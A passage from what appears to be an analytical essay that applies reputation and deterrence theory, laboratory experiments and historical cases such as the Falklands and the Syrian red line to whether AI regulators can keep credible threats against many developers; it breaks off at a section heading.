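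This does not contradict Levine and Fudenberg, because a patient player may profit from its reputation for a long time before it fades, and the average payoff they calculated can still be high. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some source of new uncertainty, such as a chance that the player's type changes from time to time. Elections create this kind of uncertainty about governments.

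### Laboratory tests

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play the chain-store game for money, with each defender facing a series of different entrants over eight periods. Weak defenders earned more in any single period by giving way, while tough ones always earned more by fighting. The weak defenders often fought all the early entrants, as the theory predicts. But they also did so in sessions where the experimenters had included no tough defenders, and play contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that the experiment simplified the players' choices so much that it reveals little about real price wars.

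Tingley and Walter (2011) used the same payoffs in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* to test whether the number of entrants matters. They recruited participants through a laboratory at Princeton University and assigned each session either four or eight entrants per defender. Entrants knew that a defender had a one-third chance of being tough and could see how it had treated earlier entrants. A weak defender received 160 points for giving way, 70 for fighting and 300 if the entrant stayed out. Fighting therefore earned it 90 points less than giving way, while each later entrant it deterred earned it 140 more. The participants played the sequence four times and earned between $18 and $30.

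In theory, weak defenders with eight entrants should have fought the first three every time, and those entrants should have stayed out. With four entrants, weak defenders should have fought less consistently, and about 36% of entrants should have come in at each step until the defender backed down. More than 80% of first entrants actually came in with four entrants, and the rate was similar with eight. Most weak defenders gave way to the first entrant in both versions, and they did so more often with eight entrants than with four, the opposite of the prediction. With practice, play moved somewhat closer to the theory, but even in the fourth round, weak defenders with eight entrants still backed down against the first one about half the time.

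Reputations did form from about the third period. Entrants then mostly stayed away from defenders who had never backed down, and they were significantly more likely to challenge those who had. Weak defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that period and more in later ones. In separate one-shot games, where a reputation was useless, weak defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time, so most of the fighting in the longer games was probably meant to build a reputation. That 8% may also help explain why people in Jung and colleagues' experiment fought even when the experimenters had planted no tough defenders among them. In the theory, a chance that small of meeting someone who likes to fight is often enough to support a reputation.

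The weak defenders also kept fighting too long. Jung and colleagues found that half of the inexperienced weak defenders who had not yet backed down fought in the second-to-last period, when a reputation could influence only one more entrant. Some of Tingley and Walter's participants wrote afterwards that they always fought until the last move. Others advised taking the 160 points every time, apparently without considering the entrants still to come. Nearly half the defenders never tried to build a reputation.

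These experiments are good evidence that people can build a reputation for resolve and that others respond to it, at least when the history is public and the rules are clear. They are weaker evidence that a defender facing more challengers will do more to build its reputation, because Tingley and Walter tested only two numbers of entrants, four and eight. They also warn against assuming that government leaders will behave like undergraduates, though they suspect that leaders, too, differ in how well they play.

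### How well the model fits AI developers

A new AI regulator resembles Kreps and Wilson's defender in some important ways. Developers can't be sure how much it minds a court battle or a quarrel with a large company, so they have reason to watch its early cases for clues. It often loses more by enforcing than it gains from the case at hand, and nobody knows which case will be its last. The model suggests that even a regulator with little or no record can deter developers if they think it might be tough.

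The assumption about gains fits much less well. Kreps and Wilson's entrants all have the same b, which is below 1. A company that wants to skip an expensive safety test may have a b of 0.5, and reputation should work well against it. A developer who believes that one more training run would put it permanently ahead of every rival may have a b close to 1, or above 1 if it thinks that lead is worth any penalty the government can impose. No reputation for resolve would stop a developer whose b is above 1, so the deterrer would have to deny it the chips or otherwise make the project fail.

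Superintelligence could also bring back the last period. If a developer is about to build a system that would make its owner impossible to punish, there are no later challengers to deter, so the defender has no reputational reason to act. Rival states that sabotaged such a project out of fear, as *Superintelligence Strategy* expects, would be tough defenders in the model's terms, because they would gain from the fight itself. A reputation is more useful against the long series of smaller violations before that point.

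Developers also see less than the entrants in the model do, since settlements can be private and sabotage can look like a technical fault. Cripps and colleagues' result implies that a deterrer that works mostly in secret will struggle to keep a reputation for toughness that does not match its true preferences. A regulator that published each decision, including its reasons for dropping a case, would come closer to the conditions in which reputations last.

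In the model the defender's type never changes, but a change of government can suddenly replace a tough regulator with a weak one. Developers must then estimate p again, and the old government's record is a poor guide. This limits the damage from a retreat, but also reduces what a government can expect to gain from a fight late in its term. Large companies, unlike Selten's shopkeepers, come back for many rounds and may outlast several governments. They can earn a reputation for fighting every penalty in court, which makes the contest more like the game of chicken.

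In the model, entrants arrive in a fixed order, and the defender always has the resources to fight the next one. But AI developers may cross a line at the same time, and a small agency may not have the staff to pursue them all. The model also treats a single retreat as proof that the defender is not tough, because a tough defender never gives way. A real regulator may drop a case for reasons unrelated to resolve.

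## Whether many challengers make a bluff easier to call

A government that bluffs in front of forty AI developers seems to run a greater risk than one that bluffs in front of a single rival, because any of the forty could expose it. A developer has to break the rule and then see the government back down to call the bluff. More developers means more chances for that to happen, but each developer also has a reason to let someone else go first, and the government has more to lose by backing down.

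### More chances of a test

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of testing the threat in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of n developers tests it is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 5% with one developer, 40% with ten and 87% with forty. To keep the overall chance at 5% with forty developers, the deterrer would have to reduce each developer's chance to about 0.13%.

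A larger group is also more likely to contain someone with an unusually strong reason to break the rule. If every developer puts the chance of punishment at 90%, only those who stand to gain more than 90% of the penalty will test the threat. If one developer in ten has that much to gain, a group of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one of them, and a group of forty has a 99% chance. A deterrer facing a whole industry therefore has to convince whichever developer is most tempted.

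The calculation exaggerates the danger if developers don't decide independently, and they often won't, since they read the same news and hire the same law firms. Suppose that in nine years out of ten no developer tests the threat, but in the tenth a court ruling casts doubt on it and each developer tests it with probability one half. Each developer's average chance of testing it is still 5% a year, but the chance that at least one does is about 10%, whether there are ten developers or forty. With forty developers, about twenty would break the rule together in the year of the ruling.

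### Waiting for someone else to go first

A developer that tests a threat alone risks punishment, while everyone who watches learns the result without that risk. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this kind of problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma, in which several players would all benefit if one of them made a sacrifice, but each would prefer that another did. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the model to people evacuating a building who could stop to rescue an injured person.

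Let c be the cost of testing the threat, including the risk of punishment, and let v be the value to each developer of knowing the result. A developer that tests ends up with v − c. A developer that waits gets v if at least one of the others tests, and nothing otherwise. If everyone waits with the same probability q, the two choices are equally good when

v − c = v × (1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1))

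The probability that all n developers wait is q^n, or (c/v)^(n/(n−1)). The table compares the results for c/v = 0.3 with those for developers who act independently.

| Developers | At least one tests, if each has an independent 5% chance | Each one's chance of testing in the volunteer's dilemma | At least one tests in the volunteer's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 70% | 91% |
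| 10 | 40% | 13% | 74% |
| 40 | 87% | 3% | 71% |

A lone developer always tests here, because the value of the answer (v) exceeds the burden of testing (c) and nobody else will provide the answer. As the group grows, each member becomes less willing to go first, and the overall chance of a test falls, but never below 1 − c/v, which is 70% in this example. Free-riding therefore gives a deterrer little protection when c is small relative to v. If c is 90% of v, the chance of a test is 19% with two developers and 11% with ten.

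Experiments support only part of this. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), they find that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, as the theory predicts, but typically not that larger groups are less likely to produce a volunteer. The paper also considers contributions that only sometimes succeed, in which case a larger group can make success either more or less likely. Tests of a regulator often have this uncertainty, because a company may escape punishment for reasons that reveal little about whether the regulator is bluffing. A deterrer would be unwise to count on its challengers waiting for one another forever.

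Waiting for someone else to test also has to be cheap. Suppose a test costs $30 million, the answer is worth $100 million to each of ten developers, and testing now also brings $20 million in sales that waiting would forfeit. Those sales cut the net cost of testing to $10 million and raise the chance that someone tests from 74% to 92%. If they were worth more than $30 million, every developer would test at once. A company that could save money by skipping a safety test may be happy to let a competitor skip one first, but a company racing to release the most capable model probably won't be.

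### When a bluff stops being a bluff

Both calculations treat the deterrer's response as fixed. But a deterrer that would otherwise let a violation pass may punish it when others are watching. Wilson (1987) calls this the demonstration effect in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, a paper for a workshop on preventing nuclear war. A fight is worth more to the defender when more entrants are still to come.

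Suppose punishing a violator would cost a regulator $40 million more than it would gain from that case alone. If it backs down, every other developer's chance of breaking the rule rises from 5% to 25%, and each violation does $10 million of harm. Backing down therefore costs the regulator an expected $2 million for each developer watching. With ten developers in the market, nine are watching, so backing down would cost $18 million. That is less than the $40 million cost of punishing, so the regulator's threat is a bluff. With forty developers, backing down would cost $78 million, so the same regulator with the same preferences would punish.

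To see how this combines with the greater number of tests, suppose that the cost of punishing could be anything from zero to $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The regulator backs down when the cost is higher than the harm it expects from the onlookers. If each developer still has a 5% chance of testing the threat, the results are as follows:

| Developers | At least one tests the threat | Regulator would back down | Someone calls a bluff |
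|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 82% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 62% | 40% |
| 40 | 87% | 22% | 19% |
| 51 | 93% | 0% | 0% |

As the number of developers grows, the chance that someone calls a bluff rises at first and then falls. In this example it peaks at about twenty developers, which is enough to make a test likely but too few to make every fight worthwhile for the regulator. The numbers are invented, and different ones would move the peak. If the regulator thinks onlookers will ignore a retreat, it has no reason to fight to deter them, and the chance of a called bluff keeps rising with the number of developers.

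The successive-entrant model of Kreps and Wilson has a similar pattern. Suppose entrants think there is a 10% chance that the defender is tough, and they gain as much if the defender gives way as they lose if it fights. The defender then gives way to a lone entrant 90% of the time, to the first of two entrants 80% of the time, and to the first of three 60% of the time. The first of four stays out. Entry still begins once only three remain, so adding entrants delays when someone calls the bluff but does not rule it out.

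Real defenders may not follow this logic, and those in Tingley and Walter's experiment did not. Wilson notes that another experiment, by Isaac and Smith, found no predatory pricing (price wars intended to drive out competitors) where theory suggested it should occur. Wilson doubts that findings about markets carry over to politics, but thinks they can refute sweeping generalizations. The market findings do refute the claim that more challengers always make a bluff easier to call.

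### Challengers who move at once

The deterrer has more reason to fight when more challengers have yet to decide. If all forty developers have already broken the rule, punishing one of them deters nobody. In the chain-store model, potential entrants decide one at a time, and with the beliefs and gains just described, 17 of 20 stay out before anyone enters. If the same 20 decided simultaneously, and only once, a weak defender would have no later challengers to deter and would give way to them all. Each potential entrant would then see only a 10% chance of a fight, so all 20 would enter.

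*Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1987) studies an incumbent that competes with several entrants at once. Each entrant competes only with the incumbent but watches all the other contests. Under some conditions, adding entrants lets the incumbent's reputation dominate the game, much as it can when entrants arrive one after another, but under others, adding simultaneous entrants has a very different effect.

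Simultaneous contests that last a long time are closer to sequential ones, because everyone can reconsider. If a regulator is suing ten companies at once and settles with one on lenient terms, the other nine can still react. But if each case is over in a day, or if the violation is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, nothing the others learn can change what they do. A deterrer is therefore weakest when something prompts many developers to act at the same time, even if it has the staff to pursue them all.

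Fudenberg and Kreps also showed that an incumbent may prefer each entrant to see only its own contest (the "informationally isolated" case) rather than all the contests. This holds whether the incumbent faces the entrants all at once or one by one, and even when its reputation would dominate play if every entrant could see every contest.

A simple example shows how isolation could help a regulator. The regulator is in dispute with ten companies. Each has a 90% chance of being a company that will comply unless it has seen the regulator back down, and a 10% chance of being a stubborn one that never will. The regulator eventually backs down against stubborn companies. If no company can see the other cases, nine of the ten comply on average. If they can all see the other cases, one stubborn company is enough to show the rest that the regulator will back down, and there is a 65% chance that at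 least one of the ten is stubborn. If nobody complies after the regulator backs down, the average number that comply falls to about three and a half.

The example assumes that companies would believe the threat even if they knew nothing of the other cases. If they wouldn't, isolating them would make deterrence fail. All 20 of the chain store's potential competitors would enter, because each would face a defender with no reputation to protect. A deterrer therefore gains from isolating its challengers when each threat is credible on its own but a few challengers can't be deterred, and from letting them watch one another's cases when its threat would otherwise be too weak.

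### Opponents who help one another

The entrants in these models have no dealings with each other. Ghosh's Princeton doctoral dissertation, *Reputation with Multiple Opponents, and Commitment Bias in Voting* (2008), examined opponents who stay for many rounds and can affect one another's profits. Earlier work had shown that a very patient player facing one less patient opponent can use its reputation to get nearly everything, leaving the opponent only what it could secure in the worst case. Ghosh found that this guarantee usually fails with two or more long-lived opponents. In the worst equilibrium, the patient player may get no more than it would if everyone else set out to hurt it.

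One of Ghosh's examples has a dominant firm in a market where the monopoly profit is 1/4. Against a single patient rival, the firm can earn almost all of that by imitating a producer that always follows an aggressive plan. Ghosh then adds another rival and a tiny side market that only the two rivals share. If the dominant firm announces an aggressive plan, the rivals produce enough to push the main market's price to zero. Each rival goes along because the other would otherwise punish it by halving its profit in the side market. The dominant firm does better to stop imitating the aggressive producer and accept a third of the monopoly profit, or 1/12, though similar strategies could leave it with almost nothing.

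In another example, where firms have limited capacity, facing three opponents instead of one cuts the dominant firm's guaranteed profit from 3/16 to less than 1/100. The abstract *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* reports the same result and adds that it fits some evidence that firms share markets more equally when there are three or more of them than when there are two.

Leading AI companies also have side markets, since they buy computing power from one another, invest in one another and lobby together. They could agree to defy a rule jointly and penalize any member that complied, but this would require great patience. If the side market in Ghosh's first example were a tenth the size of the main one, each rival would have to value next year's profit at about 99.75% of this year's before it would sacrifice earnings to keep the other's cooperation. AI companies are also competitors,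 and most would be pleased to see a regulator delay someone else's model. The guarantee still holds when no opponent can affect another's profits and play in one contest reveals nothing about the patient player's type in the others. Small open-weight groups in different countries come fairly close to meeting the first condition, although they can still read about one another's cases.

### What other developers can see

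Whether a deterrer punishes a developer or backs down, its response influences other developers only if they can see it. Suppose the deterrer is bluffing and would never punish anyone. Forty developers decide one after another, each with a 5% chance of breaking the rule. If none of them can see what happened to the others, about two will break it on average. If they can all see, and every later developer breaks the rule once one has got away with it, the average is about 23.

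This seems to favour a deterrer that keeps its cases secret, but secrecy also gives it less reason to fight. The regulator with forty developers and a $40 million cost of punishing was willing to fight because a retreat would have cost it $78 million. If only half of the onlookers would hear of the retreat, retreating would cost $39 million, which is less than punishing, and the threat would become a bluff again. In the table above, where the cost of punishing is uncertain, the chance that someone calls a bluff would rise from 19% to 53%. The developer that called the bluff would gain, but fewer others would find out.

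An obvious compromise is to publicize the punishments and hide the retreats. Observers who suspect this will discount what they see, because a list of ten fines looks the same whether there were ten violations or twenty. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models a patient player who may be honest and never erase anything from its record, or opportunistic and able to erase an action for a small loss of payoff. An opportunistic player can eventually build a good record and profit from it. But if it expects to play for long enough, its overall payoff must be close to the worst the other players could impose on it. The practical answer for a regulator is to make erasing difficult, for example by letting an outside body publish how many cases the regulator opens and how each one ends.

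The challenger has some control over visibility too. A smuggler who gets banned chips past customs has good reason to keep the success quiet, so other smugglers learn little from it, whereas a company that releases a forbidden model cannot hide it and may want the publicity. The challenger's size also affects what others can learn. Wilson describes a large resort hotel that does not cut its prices when a small guest house opens next door, because matching the guest house's prices would cost the hotel more than losing a few guests. Similarly, a small developer that escapes punishment may have shown only that the regulator ignores small developers.

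Observers also need to know whose conduct they are watching. *Free Riding and Incentives to Invest* (Filipovich, 2002) adds a second defender to Kreps and Wilson's model and assumes that entrants cannot tell the two apart. A defender that always fought could at best lead entrants to expect a fight half the time, since they might be facing the other one. When entrants also pooled what they knew, each defender could leave the fighting to the other, and in some cases neither built a reputation however long the game lasted. The problem largely disappeared in a two-period version in which each defender knew whether the other was tough. A coalition of governments that threatens developers jointly, without saying which member will act, could face a similar volunteer's dilemma, with each member leaving enforcement to the others.

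### Which developers are likely to call a bluff

The number of challengers alone poses the greatest danger where developers act in private and differ widely in what they have to gain, as in chip smuggling. Smugglers rarely see one another's results, so they do not wait for one another, and an agency gains little reputation from cases that few smugglers hear about. More smugglers therefore mean more tests, and the agency's best protection is to make each attempt less likely to succeed.

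When companies wait for someone else to test a threat, the delay is more likely to protect the deterrer if results are public and going first brings no lasting advantage. Rules on safety testing, record-keeping or incident reporting are likely to meet both conditions, because a company that sees a competitor get away with a violation can copy it the following month. The protection lasts only until one company gets away with breaking the rule, since the others then have no reason to wait.

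An audience strengthens the deterrer's resolve when developers reach the line at different times, can see how the deterrer treated those before them, and believe it expects to face many more. A licensing system for large training runs could meet these conditions if the regulator published its decisions. It would meet them less well if a new chip or training method brought a dozen companies to the threshold in the same month.

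An audience of other developers gives a government little extra reason to stop a project that could end the government's ability to restrain anyone. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies repeated games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. It finds that in such games a reputation can be useless even to a patient player whose actions are all visible.

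## Whether observers read a retreat as a lack of resolve

A developer that sees a government back down has to work out why. The government may have lacked the resolve to punish, or it may have had a weak legal case, too few investigators or an election a month away. The developer learns much about how its own violation would be treated only if the government lacked resolve. Schelling's argument depends on observers favouring that explanation, but since the 1990s several political scientists have argued that governments watching one another usually don't.

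### Circumstances or character

*Reputation and International Politics* (Mercer 1996) examines how governments explained one another's conduct in a series of crises before the First World War. According to Mercer, deterrence theory predicts that a state that yields will look irresolute and one that stands firm resolute. Mercer drew a rival prediction from social psychology. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. Observers would therefore attribute an adversary's retreat to the situation and not count on another, but would take its firmness as a sign of its character.

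If Mercer is right, a state can earn a reputation among its adversaries for resolve but not for lacking it. Its allies, however, dislike a retreat, so the same psychology should lead them to blame it on the state's character.

AI developers could split in a similar way. A company that hopes to release a forbidden model welcomes a regulator's retreat and, on this theory, would attribute it to luck. A company that has spent heavily on obeying the rule resents the retreat and may decide that the regulator is weak. The regulator would then lose credibility mainly with the companies that had been complying, and some of them might stop. But wishful thinking could have the opposite effect, since a company that badly wants to release its model would also like to believe that nobody will punish it.

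According to Dafoe and colleagues, Mercer found that people did not consistently use past behaviour to predict similar behaviour later. *Selling Schelling Short* objects that Mercer set deterrence theory too hard a test. In his version of the theory, a state's conduct in the last crisis should determine what everyone expects of it in the next. Even if past conduct did not determine those expectations, it may still have influenced them.

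### Power and interests in the present

The political scientist Daryl Press argued that leaders judge a threat by whether the adversary has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and pay little attention to what the adversary did last time. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), he tested this on the crises of the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly made concessions to Nazi Germany. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. Press found that they did not base these judgements on whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments.

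*What causes credibility?*, Press's 2001 doctoral thesis, uses American and British archives to study three Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and then dropped them, yet its credibility with Western officials grew. If observers read retreats as weakness, those officials should have taken each new threat less seriously.

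The same officials worried constantly about their own reputations. Press, quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, remarks that leaders take care to keep their own commitments but pay no attention to whether their adversaries keep theirs. A regulator's fear that developers will see a retreat as weakness is therefore poor evidence that they will.

However, Press's Berlin evidence does not rule out the possibility that broken threats damaged Soviet credibility. Press's theory attributes the rise in Soviet credibility to growing Soviet power, but that growth could have outweighed some damage from the broken threats. Press can answer that the officials hardly ever mentioned past Soviet conduct when they judged a threat, so the argument depends heavily on what they wrote down.

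Shiping Tang, another political scientist, went further. According to *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015), Tang claims that reputations for resolve cannot form between states at all, because the international system is anarchic, with no authority above governments to protect them. A government that mistakes a determined rival for a weak one may end up in a war from which nobody will rescue it, so it has good reason to assume that rivals will fight, whatever they did before.

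That reasoning might apply to two great powers threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but it applies much less to a company facing a regulator. Courts and statutes limit what the company can lose by misjudging the regulator, so it can act on its best guess instead of assuming the worst.

### How past conduct could matter without anyone mentioning it

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that Mercer and Press looked for reputation in the wrong form and at the wrong time. Press treats past actions and present interests as competing explanations of credibility. But observers can't directly see how much a government cares about an issue, and one of the best clues is what the government has given up or endured for it. Past conduct can therefore change an observer's estimate of the government's interests, and so change whether the observer believes its next threat.

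Suppose developers think the most a regulator would spend to enforce a rule is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100 million. The regulator lets the first violation pass, and developers know that punishing it would have cost $40 million. They can conclude that the regulator's limit is below $40 million. Punishing the next violation would cost $30 million. Before the retreat, developers would have given a 70% chance that the regulator would pay that much. Now they would give a 25% chance, because only a quarter of the range from zero to $40 million lies above $30 million.

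A lawyer advising the second company might then write in a memo, without mentioning the first case, that the regulator does not care much about this rule. A historian who later read the memo would count it as evidence for Press, even though the lawyer had formed that opinion because of the first case.

The same example is also consistent with Mercer's view. If developers believe that an approaching election raised the cost of punishing the first violation to $90 million, they learn from the retreat only that the regulator's limit is below $90 million. The chance that it would spend $30 million next time falls only from 70% to 67%. A retreat does less harm when observers think it would have been harder to stand firm.

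Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's second point is that the effects of reputation should appear mainly in general deterrence, in whether challenges happen at all, whereas Press studied crises already under way. Leaders know the other side's past conduct before a crisis and take it into account when they decide whether to start one. Once the crisis has begun, they concentrate on new information, such as the other side's troop movements and messages.

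Their main example is Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain would negotiate instead of fighting. He pointed to its conduct since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where he thought it had abandoned 600,000 British subjects. Argentina's leaders discussed this record before the invasion. In the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British task force, they repeatedly said that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but no longer explained why they thought so. A researcher who studied only those weeks would find no direct evidence that Britain's reputation influenced them.

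Britain did fight, and won. War on the Rocks reports that the Argentines discovered the British did not regard the Falklands as just another colony. Argentina's inference from earlier British retreats was wrong, and in that sense Press is right that present interests decide what a country does. But Schelling's premise is about what challengers believe, and Britain had to fight a war because Argentina had misread those retreats.

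Dafoe and colleagues add two reasons why reputations might not show up in archives. Officials seldom write down what their colleagues already know, and that often includes a rival's reputation. Leaders also choose when to retreat. If they stand firm whenever backing down would badly damage their reputation, historians will have only the least harmful retreats to study.

### What Press can reply

Press partly anticipated the argument about interests. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo acknowledge that his book accepts that if a leader judged an adversary's interests from its record, this would be evidence that reputations matter. They complain that his case studies paid little attention to the possibility. The Berlin crises still give Press a fair answer. If dropped threats had taught Western officials that the Soviets cared little about Berlin, the officials' estimate of Soviet resolve should have fallen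 between 1958 and 1962, whether or not they wrote down the reason.

The argument about timing is harder for Press to answer. In his book, as quoted in Dartmouth Now's *Quoted* (2014), Press says that power and interests drive credibility "at least during crises". With that qualification, both sides could be right, because past conduct might affect whether a challenge occurs and current power might decide how it ends. But Press also concluded in his thesis that countries should not fight to build a reputation for credibility. Evidence from crises alone cannot support such broad advice, because a reputation may be most valuable for preventing crises.

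Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, another sceptic, replied directly in War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016). Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also have statistics linking retreats to later challenges, but she objects that the data record who won earlier disputes, not what anyone concluded about resolve. She also distinguishes three kinds of resolve: willingness to start military action, to keep bearing the costs of a conflict, and to inflict violence on the opponent.

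The distinction helps to explain Saddam Hussein's decision to resist the United States before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He drew lessons from American retreats. He said that the United States had left Lebanon as soon as some marines were killed there in 1983, and War on the Rocks lists later episodes that strengthened his belief, including the withdrawal of peacekeepers from Somalia in 1993. But Pfundstein Chamberlain points out that he expected the Americans to attack and doubted their willingness to accept the casualties needed to overthrow him.

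Saddam's reasoning is good evidence that a leader can read retreats as a lack of resolve, and that the lesson he draws can be quite specific. A company might similarly be sure that a regulator will open a case against it, because the regulator always does, and still expect the regulator to settle cheaply after two years of appeals. To change the company's mind, the regulator would have to see an expensive case through to the end, not just open more cases.

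### Experiments on judging resolve

Survey experiments let researchers change one fact and see how people's beliefs change, which archives rarely allow. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) recruited 1,804 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. Some were randomly assigned to read that A had backed down in its last two disputes with B, and others that it had stood firm. Those who read that A had backed down put the chance of it standing firm this time at 35% on average, compared with 80% among those who read that it had stood firm. The gap was about the same whether A was stronger or weaker than B.

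The country kept part of its reputation after a change of leader. When the description gave A's leader complete control of foreign policy, past firmness raised estimates by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a new one had taken over. A change of leader mattered less when leaders had very little control.

Renshon and colleagues then repeated the test with new participants and a detailed, realistic confrontation between the United States and Iran. Participants put the chance that Iran would stand firm at 32% if it had backed down before and 66% if it had not. Past behaviour still had a large effect on their estimates, even though it was now a small part of a much longer text and the participants, again in the United States, were judging an adversary of their own country. A change of leader made less difference than in the first study.

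These results count against the claim that observers ignore the past, but they do not settle the argument with Mercer. The experiments compared countries that had backed down with countries that had stood firm. Mercer expects a country to gain a reputation by standing firm but not by backing down, so firmness alone could have produced the whole difference. The experiments had no third group that learned nothing about the country's past, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the retreats.

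The size of the effects is also uncertain. Renshon and colleagues say their experiments are better at showing that the effect exists, and its direction, than at measuring its size in real life. They expect leaders to draw stronger inferences than the public because leaders reason more carefully. But leaders also have intelligence reports and military assessments, so past behaviour could influence them less than it influenced participants who had just read a few paragraphs.

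Press's theory also raises the question of whether observers still use past behaviour when they know about power and interests. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of a description to separate the influence of each. They found that ordinary citizens relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions, and called these citizens "intuitive deterrence theorists". People apparently use both Press's explanation and Schelling's.

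Danielle Lupton reached a compatible result for new leaders in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020). In a survey experiment described in the chapter *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, the state's existing reputation and its interest in the dispute were the only background features that consistently affected how people judged a new leader's resolve. What the leader then said and did also mattered.

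Another of Lupton's chapters, *A Reputation for Resolute Action*, covers the Soviet side of the Berlin crisis and examines what Nikita Khrushchev thought of President Eisenhower. Eisenhower's early statements created expectations about how he would behave. But he failed to confirm a reputation for resolve at the Geneva summit of 1955, because Khrushchev thought Secretary of State Dulles was in charge of the negotiations. Developers can face a similar question about who is in charge when an agency drops a case. If they think a minister ordered it to, they will draw conclusions about the minister, and the agency's reputation may suffer little.

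*Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (2026), a study of how people perceived Chinese resolve in a crisis, examines whether these cues are enough to explain such judgments or whether observers' attitudes also play a part. If they do, a developer that already despises a regulator could see weakness in a decision that a friendlier company would call prudent.

Language models also draw conclusions from restraint. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models, all since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. When there was no deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and acted with restraint. Its opponents escalated against it, and it lost every such game. In its written reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 called GPT-5.2 one of the "systematic bluffers". With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games. In one, Claude was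 far ahead with a turn to go and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was cracking, but GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won. The models treated restraint as weakness, and this misled them when a deadline changed what was at stake, much as Press would expect. However, Payne instructed the models to assess their opponent's credibility every turn, so the study cannot show whether they would have considered past conduct unprompted. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, so the restraint they were judging was never a full retreat.

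### The Syrian red line

Researchers tell participants in an experiment that a country backed down, but real observers often have to judge for themselves whether it did. The American response to chemical weapons in Syria shows how hard that can be. President Obama had set a red line against moving or using the weapons and warned of "enormous consequences" if Syria crossed it. After the sarin attack of August 2013, his administration argued for air strikes but never carried them out, because Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and destroy his stockpile.

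The United States had promised to punish the use of chemical weapons, but when Assad's forces used them, no American strike followed. Observers who read this as a lack of resolve had reason to doubt the next American threat. *Selling Schelling Short* argues instead that the threat of air strikes worked, because it forced Assad to give up weapons that a few weeks of bombing might not have destroyed. On that reading, observers should have concluded that American threats were worth taking seriously.

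The second reading is also awkward for the sceptics. Many opponents of air strikes cited Mercer and Press to argue that American credibility was not at stake, and some also said that the United States had no tangible interest in Syria that could make its threat believable. If they were right about that, and only power and interests mattered, Assad should have ignored the threat. The sceptics can reply that he may have seen a greater American interest in Syria than those critics did, or that he had other reasons to make the deal.

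Later events can be read either way. In December 2014 the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention reported compelling evidence that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in Syria, and witnesses described helicopters, which suggested the government was responsible. Assad may have learned in 2013 that he could get away with chemical attacks. But chlorine has many industrial uses and was not part of the stockpile he had agreed to destroy, so he may instead have been exploiting a gap in the agreement.

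People also disagree about what Russia concluded. Critics of Obama said his failure to bomb Syria had encouraged Vladimir Putin to attack Ukraine in 2014. In an interview that Pfundstein Chamberlain quotes, Fyodor Lukyanov, the editor of the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, said the two crises had nothing to do with each other. Lukyanov could not know everything Putin was thinking, and a Russian commentator had little reason to portray Putin as an opportunist. Still, the critics pointed only to the order of events and offered no evidence of what Putin had inferred.

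Much of the disagreement arises because Obama never said exactly what he was committed to. He backed down if he had promised to punish any use of chemical weapons, but if he had only promised to make sure that Assad could not keep using them, the deal largely kept that promise, at least until the chlorine attacks. War on the Rocks suggests that leaders can limit damage to their reputations by sounding completely resolute only when backing down would be too harmful, and leaving themselves a way out when the commitment is less clear.

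AI regulators could easily create the same confusion. Suppose a company releases a model without the required safety tests, and a regulator threatens to ban the company's products. The company withdraws the model and passes the tests, and the regulator drops the threat. Some developers will see that the regulator got the model off the market, while others will see that the company released an untested model and wasn't penalized. If the regulator had announced beforehand that it would drop any threatened ban once a company withdrew the model and passed the tests, dropping the threat would have carried out its policy. Developers could still decide that the policy was too lenient to deter them, but they would have less reason to think the regulator lacked resolve.

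## Whether a reputation carries over to other challengers and issues

A developer may decide that a government lacked resolve in someone else's case and still expect firmness in its own case. The government's retreat weakens deterrence only if other developers apply the lesson to themselves and some of them then break a rule they would otherwise have kept. Political scientists have looked for both steps in wars, border disputes and sanctions. They generally find that lessons carry over, but mainly between similar cases.

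### Rivals who keep meeting

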